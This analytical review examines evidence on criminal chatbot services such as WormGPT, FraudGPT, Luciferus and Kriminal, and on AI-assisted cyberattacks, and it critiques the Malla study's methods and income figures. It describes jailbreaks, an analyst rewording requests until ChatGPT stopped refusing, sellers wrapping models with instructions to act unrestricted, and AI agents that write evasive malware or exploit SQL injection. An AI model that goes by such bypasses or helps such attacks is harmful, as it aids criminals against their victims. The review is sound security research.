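The comparison also doesn't isolate the quality of the writing. Lin and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 Malla emails pressed the reader to hand over account details, reset a password or transfer money at once. Only nine of the older emails did this. Most of the other older emails invited the reader to call a number, reply or open an attachment, which looks less alarming. Participants who distrusted the Malla emails often mentioned the urgency. But the sellers' prompts largely determined what kind of scam the services wrote, and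 a buyer could have asked for a gentler one. The Malla websites were more clearly flawed, with few colours and simple logos, while the older phishing sites had richer designs and images.

The researchers also left out sender addresses and web addresses, since a Malla doesn't supply them. In the sample questionnaire, a fake security warning to Tesla customers has "[Link]" where the web address would go. This makes the items comparable, but it removes one of the best clues people have for spotting a fake. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the study may therefore overestimate how well the content alone would deceive people.

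### Looking for the same material in real attacks

The team also looked for signs that criminals had used the services' output. For code, it computed a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for each program it had obtained and searched VirusTotal's records for a match. Nobody had submitted any of the programs before.

This was almost inevitable, because changing a single character changes the hash, and a language model rarely writes a long program the same way twice. A criminal could have used the same service with the same prompt and still got a file that this search would miss.

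For phishing, the researchers used a looser comparison. They turned each text or page into a list of numbers and measured the cosine similarity between lists, which has a maximum of 1. They compared their samples with 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages reported since November 2022, and counted any score above 0.9 as a possible match. The closest email scored 0.64 and the closest page 0.84, so they found no matches.

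Lin and colleagues' search found no criminal use, but it is weak evidence that there was none. Seventy-one emails is a tiny sample of the world's phishing, and the researchers acknowledge that they used few prompts and had limited public data. They also don't report how similar two emails from the same service usually are. If two answers to different prompts typically score below 0.9, the search would have missed most real cases.

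Companies that run language models can see more than outside researchers because they have users' requests. OpenAI later banned accounts that had used its models to develop malware the company named ScopeCreep. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal and the malware was probably in use, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely. Outside researchers searching for matching files could not have connected the malware to a language model.

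### Was it cheap?

Lin and colleagues report that Mallas cost $5 to $199 and call them a more economical way to get malicious code than traditional malware, which they price at $399. Neither end of the range is well supported, because their price list contains nothing at $5 and the $199 was the monthly fee for BLACKHATGPT, which the team paid for but never received.

The $399 is the price of a single product, the Charybdis worm. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another, and the seller advertised this one on Hack Forums as able to spread through Discord, Telegram and local networks. If the advert is honest, the buyer gets a finished program, whereas a Malla writes pieces of code that somebody must then assemble, test and deliver to a victim. The worm is also a one-off purchase, while a BadGPT subscriber would have paid more than $399 by the fourth month. The researchers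 didn't test the worm, so we can't tell from its price which purchase was better value.

A fairer comparison is with what a buyer could get for free. In LevelBlue's *WormGPT and FraudGPT*, a security analyst reworded the request for malicious code in WormGPT's advert as legitimate work and gave it to ChatGPT, which wrote a script to the same specification. ChatGPT refused to write the phishing email until the analyst reworded that request too. The analyst concluded that there was "not much difference" between the two products on these samples, though the WormGPT samples came from its seller's screenshots and SlashNext's single email. This conclusion agrees with the Indiana team's finding that free jailbreaks could reproduce some of MakerGPT's and XXXGPT's code.

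Prices could also differ for what was supposedly the same product. LevelBlue found FraudGPT advertised under the same seller's name for $90 to $200 a month on different sites, and couldn't tell whether the difference came from the sites' fees, greed or an impersonator.

### WormGPT's income

Lin and colleagues traced payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that they linked to WormGPT. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the Bitcoin address received 27 payments and the Ethereum address received 57. They valued these at $26,783 and $1,542 respectively, and called the total of $28,325 "staggering".

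Those figures average about $992 per payment in Bitcoin and $27 per payment in ether, Ethereum's currency. The listed price was €109 a month, or roughly $120, but prices varied by version. LevelBlue reports prices of €60 to €100 a month, €550 a year and €5,000 for a private build, and Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* gives a range of $70 to $5,600. A mixture of annual licences and private builds could produce the Bitcoin average, but the ether average is lower than any of these prices.

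Lin and colleagues seem to have made a mistake in converting the cryptocurrency payments to dollars. The Bitcoin address received 0.2414 bitcoin, which would be worth $26,783 only if one bitcoin cost about $111,000. The price was around $30,000 until mid-August, according to Fortune (2023), and had dipped below $25,000 by the week the payments ended (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023). On 13 October, the day after the study's search of the forums ended, the cryptocurrency news site Forkast priced one bitcoin at $26,745 and one ether at $1,543. These prices are within $40 and $1, respectively, of the paper's two totals. Lin and colleagues appear to have added up the price of one coin of each kind instead of the value of the coins received.

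The correct sum is easy to estimate. Ether cost $1,885 on 21 July, according to Forkast, and about $1,600 in mid-September, so:

- 0.2414 bitcoin × $25,000 to $30,000 = about $6,000 to $7,200
- 2.4116 ether × $1,600 to $1,885 = about $3,900 to $4,500

That makes roughly $10,000 to $12,000 in all, well under half the published total, and about $6,000 a month instead of the paper's $15,965.

The new averages also fit the price list. Ether payments average between $68 and $80, about the price of the cheapest monthly subscription. Bitcoin payments average between $224 and $268, and a mix of monthly and annual licences would explain that range. For instance, 20 payments of $120 and seven of $600 average $244. At most one buyer can have paid the full €5,000 for a private build through these addresses, because one such sale would make up most of the Bitcoin total.

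Even the corrected figure may not match the original WormGPT's income. It could be too low, since sales began three weeks before the first recorded payment and the seller may have used other addresses. The seller claimed about 200 customers, more than twice the number of payments the researchers found. The seller also told Krebs on Security that only 30% to 35% of the work was their own, so several people may have been entitled to a share of the money.

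Some of the money may have gone to impostors rather than the seller. Payments continued for about five weeks after the seller announced the closure, when Kaspersky was finding sites that seemed to sell fake access. Lin and colleagues checked that the amounts matched the advertised prices, but an impostor could have charged the same prices. The payment records for the two addresses don't show how many buyers ever received a chatbot, and the researchers received nothing when they paid for WormGPT.

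## How much do cybercriminals rely on such services?

Branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT seem to play a small part in cybercrime, and general-purpose models a much larger one. The broadest evidence comes from criminals' own discussions, which Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They released the study in March and later added data up to July.

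### The forum study

The researchers collected 97,895 threads that were started between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025 and contained words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" or "model". Many of these threads may have little to do with AI, because one post with the word "model" was enough to include a whole thread.

Two people read 3,203 of the threads closely. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics a program found in the data. A language model picked the other 2,603 by looking for talk of "vibe coding", which means having AI write a program from plain-language requests. One of the two readers also went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

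Hughes and colleagues call products like WormGPT "Dark AI". Sellers advertised them on most of the major forums until late 2024, and many users asked for free access. Users wrote very little about whether the products helped them, and many who did said they weren't much use or that only an expert could make the code work. Some were excited to find a chatbot that would discuss crime, though most of the conversations they pasted were very general. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using Dark AI successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. Fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any one time, and talk of Dark AI as a whole had declined since early 2024.

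The paper doesn't report how many of the 3,203 threads were about Dark AI. The number may be small, since the language model selected four fifths of them because they discussed vibe coding. The researchers also quote a message, dated to 2024, in which the supposed developers of an unnamed chatbot admit that the product was trivial. This evidence is older than that date suggests, because the wording is almost identical to the farewell message that WormGPT's seller posted in August 2023.

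Still, the lack of reported results is some evidence that few forum users have found a reliable way to use these services. Hughes and colleagues argue that anyone who had could have earned money or status by sharing it, and the forums contain many such posts about uses of AI that work. They also cite a study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, who analysed 160 threads from other forum data and found very little successful adoption of Dark AI.

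Criminals who found AI useful mostly used mainstream products, in schemes that already depended on volume. They filled spam websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, ran social media bots and kept up more conversations in romance scams. Skilled programmers saved time on routine code. Beginners got less out of AI than out of the ready-made scripts that have circulated on these forums for years.

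The paper's title refers to two possible futures. In a "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do the work of a whole gang. In "vibercrime", coding assistants make it easier to take part in cybercrime, but the business stays much the same. The researchers saw modest signs of both.

The researchers also concluded that the safety measures on mainstream chatbots were working. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Some switched to models they could run on their own computers, where an old jailbreak keeps working, but these models were slower and much less capable. The researchers think the safety measures discourage large-scale use by adding cost and effort, but don't stop a determined criminal.

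### Did the 2026 data change the conclusion?

The extended sample runs to 10 July 2026 and contains 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added 77,395 threads to a collection that had covered just over three years. The paper doesn't explain how much of the increase came from more talk about AI and how much from changes in what the archive collected.

From January, many forum users began using Anthropic's Claude for programming, as the software industry was doing. They mostly used it for the ordinary code that an illegal business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, and more swindlers offered fake access to Claude.

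The conclusion about AI in general changed because its use, patchy in 2025, was widespread by mid-2026. Hughes and colleagues report no revival of Dark AI, so the conclusion about it stayed the same, but the new evidence for this is thin. The language model had picked 548 of the 575 threads they read closely for the update. In the first round, the researchers had warned that the threads it picked would give a "wholly misleading" picture if used alone.

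The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* summed up the message to industry as "don't panic yet". It came out before the researchers presented the peer-reviewed paper in June 2026, so it couldn't have reflected the July data.

### Forum posts and laboratory tests

Hughes and colleagues mention Malla only briefly. They note, fairly, that Lin and colleagues did the work in 2023 and that models, tools and safeguards have improved considerably since then.

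They object more broadly to laboratory studies of what a jailbroken model can do. Experts with time and equipment may get results that an ordinary criminal can't. Even a method that works may cost more than an old script that does the same job. The researchers compare such demonstrations to Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of a computer's memory. Academics know the attack well, but criminals rarely use it.

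This objection applies only partly to Malla. Lin and colleagues bought products that criminals were selling and used prompts from the sellers' own adverts, so they saw what a customer would get, which forum posts can't show. The failures in their exploit test also match the forum complaints. The objection is stronger against the evasion rates, because code that compiles and passes a scan may still be less useful to a criminal than a script that is already available.

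Forum data don't show what people do in private. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from forums anyone can join and leave out closed groups and larger gangs. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, describes a case they could easily have missed. The security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to people who worked with two ransomware groups. The servers held the AI messages, stolen credentials, and 46 versions of a program for encrypting victims' files.

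### What sellers offered in 2026

The trade in criminal chatbots continues. The Russian security company RED Security counted about five times as many forum adverts for AI attack and fraud tools as a year earlier, according to CNews' *RED Security* (2026). This finding and the Cambridge data could both be true, because sellers can post more adverts while buyers discuss the tools less, and "AI tools" covers more than chatbots.

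BI.ZONE, another Russian company, analysed over 7,400 AI-related posts for *Dark AI* (2026). More than 77% were about getting round the restrictions on public models, and 22% were about uncensored models. BI.ZONE says the subject came up only sporadically before 2025, but Hughes and colleagues saw interest in Dark AI peak well before that, so the trend evidently depends on which forums one reads.

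One of the new products was Luciferus. On 24 August the security company Sophos found it advertised on Exploit, a forum that had also carried adverts for WormGPT. The advert listed plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while prices on the service's own website ranged from $22 to $47.14. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus ran on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

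*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. Luciferus supplied the source code and an explanation in Russian, but Sophos did not run the code. The test confirms that the service answers such requests, but it is weak support for Sophos's conclusion that AI services give less skilled people abilities that only experienced developers used to have.

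BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models, and none produced a tool that was ready to use. The best scripts were well structured, but important parts were broken or worked only partly, and the worst scripts didn't run. BI.ZONE also found subscriptions from $6 to $990 a month, an even wider range than Lin and colleagues reported for 2023.

MessiahGPT, at $8 for a subscription, was near the bottom of that range. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) covers research by the security company Trellix on this supposedly uncensored model. Neither the price nor the word "uncensored" is evidence of how well it works, and a seller can use that word for a jailbroken commercial model, as happened with EscapeGPT in 2023.

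Kriminal, a chatbot that promises criminals "no filters, no guardrails" and takes payment in cryptocurrency, is a similar case. Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) that researchers at the security company ThreatDown found it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reported on 1 December that researchers from the Russian company Positive Technologies and ITMO University had examined the leaked source code of one such service, which they don't name. The code contained an open model from Mistral, with instructions to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. The service lacked two advertised features, automatic scanning for ways into a network and viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid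 detection, and mostly paraphrased public articles on cybersecurity. Only about 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid, which fits the many requests for free access that Hughes and colleagues found on the forums.

The researchers concluded that sellers were charging $60 to $700 for ordinary models presented as special hacking tools. Lin and colleagues had found much the same in 2023, except that eight of the nine services they examined relied on OpenAI. BI.ZONE now estimates that about 70% of uncensored products are open models that someone has trained further, and the other 30% are public models with a built-in jailbreak. If that is right, most sellers no longer depend on a company that could cut them off, a problem the 2025 study of uncensored models had raised.

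### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers had repurposed "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for security teams to test their own defences. The software connects to a language model, which chooses what to try, runs hacking tools, reads the results and tries again. The NCSC said attackers were combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

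That description does not fit a chatbot like WormGPT. Open models are free to download, and resellers of stolen access openly sell it as access to a mainstream model. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since Kriminal also resold access to a mainstream model, but under its own brand and with a jailbreak added. Still, nothing in the NCSC's account suggests that branded chatbots contributed to the rise.

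Stolen access is cheap, too. Google's threat analysts found criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to iFeng's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6, less than MessiahGPT. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company closes the account. The buyer still has to get round the model's safeguards, so a product that never refuses has some appeal, but it would have to be good to compete with stolen access.

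Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, the same type of flaw that the nine services in the Malla study failed to exploit. One success reported by a security company doesn't give a success rate, but it shows how out of date the 2023 results are as a guide to what attackers can do. It also means that BI.ZONE's conclusion in June that even the most advanced models couldn't carry out an attack alone no longer holds.

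It also gives less reason for optimism about safeguards. Loui said that many attackers were using older open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose safeguards were easy to overcome. The users Hughes and colleagues studied had found open models a poor substitute for mainstream ones. Positive Technologies and ITMO now estimate that open models match closed ones on hacking tasks five to 13 months later, so the protection from safeguards on a company's best model may not last much longer than a year.

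*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Johnson and Martin, 2026) gives no figure for the rise. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks made attackers faster and more thorough, and were cheap to run.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Buying a service is the only one of these methods that directly tests what customers receive. It exposed the gap between adverts and products in 2023, and Sophos did the same on a smaller scale with Luciferus. But a researcher who buys a service learns nothing about the other customers or what they do with the product. Forums can show what thousands of people want and complain about over several years. They are better evidence about beginners, who ask for help in public, than about professionals, who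 have little reason to explain a method that works.

AI companies can see the requests people send to their models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a cyber-espionage group had used its coding assistant in an attack. According to Hughes and colleagues, the report described the group using AI to coordinate common open-source hacking tools on a larger scale, and outside researchers questioned how autonomous and successful the attack had been. Those researchers couldn't answer these questions because AI companies generally don't publish the data behind such reports. Each company also sees only how its own models are used, and can report only the misuse it detects.

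Reports from AI companies are a poor way to count the customers of criminal chatbots. A seller who resells a commercial model under a new brand may send every buyer's requests through one account, so the model's provider would see a single busy customer. If the seller uses a downloaded model, the company that made it doesn't see the requests at all.

Security companies see attacks from the victim's side. Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who, in May 2026, was running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network and coordinating them through a commercial coding assistant. The agents wrote malware and tested it against three security products, including Sophos's own, producing nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. The same intruder later deployed ransomware. This case links AI to an actual crime, which neither the Malla study nor the forum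 study can do, but the tool was a mainstream product. Sophos also sells protection against such attacks and chose this one to open its report, so it is hardly typical.

### How later research uses Malla

Researchers mostly cite Malla as proof that criminal chatbots exist. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) study how an attacker could make an AI coding tool insert security flaws into an unsuspecting programmer's software. One way would be to run a malicious model and attract users to it. They cite Malla and services such as WormGPT, BadGPT and EscapeGPT to show that this is feasible.

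Ryu and colleagues write that some Mallas work by "training and hosting their own LLMs", but none of the nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained is known to have trained its own model. This doesn't weaken Ryu and colleagues' argument much, because a jailbreak behind a chat window would be enough for their purpose. The two attacks they built and tested instead use a victim's ChatGPT settings and a browser extension.

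Hughes and colleagues, who are far more sceptical about Dark AI, also fail to distinguish services from projects. They describe Malla as a study of "212 services" and say that its authors gained access to them, but only 14 of the 212 were services, and the team obtained nine of those.
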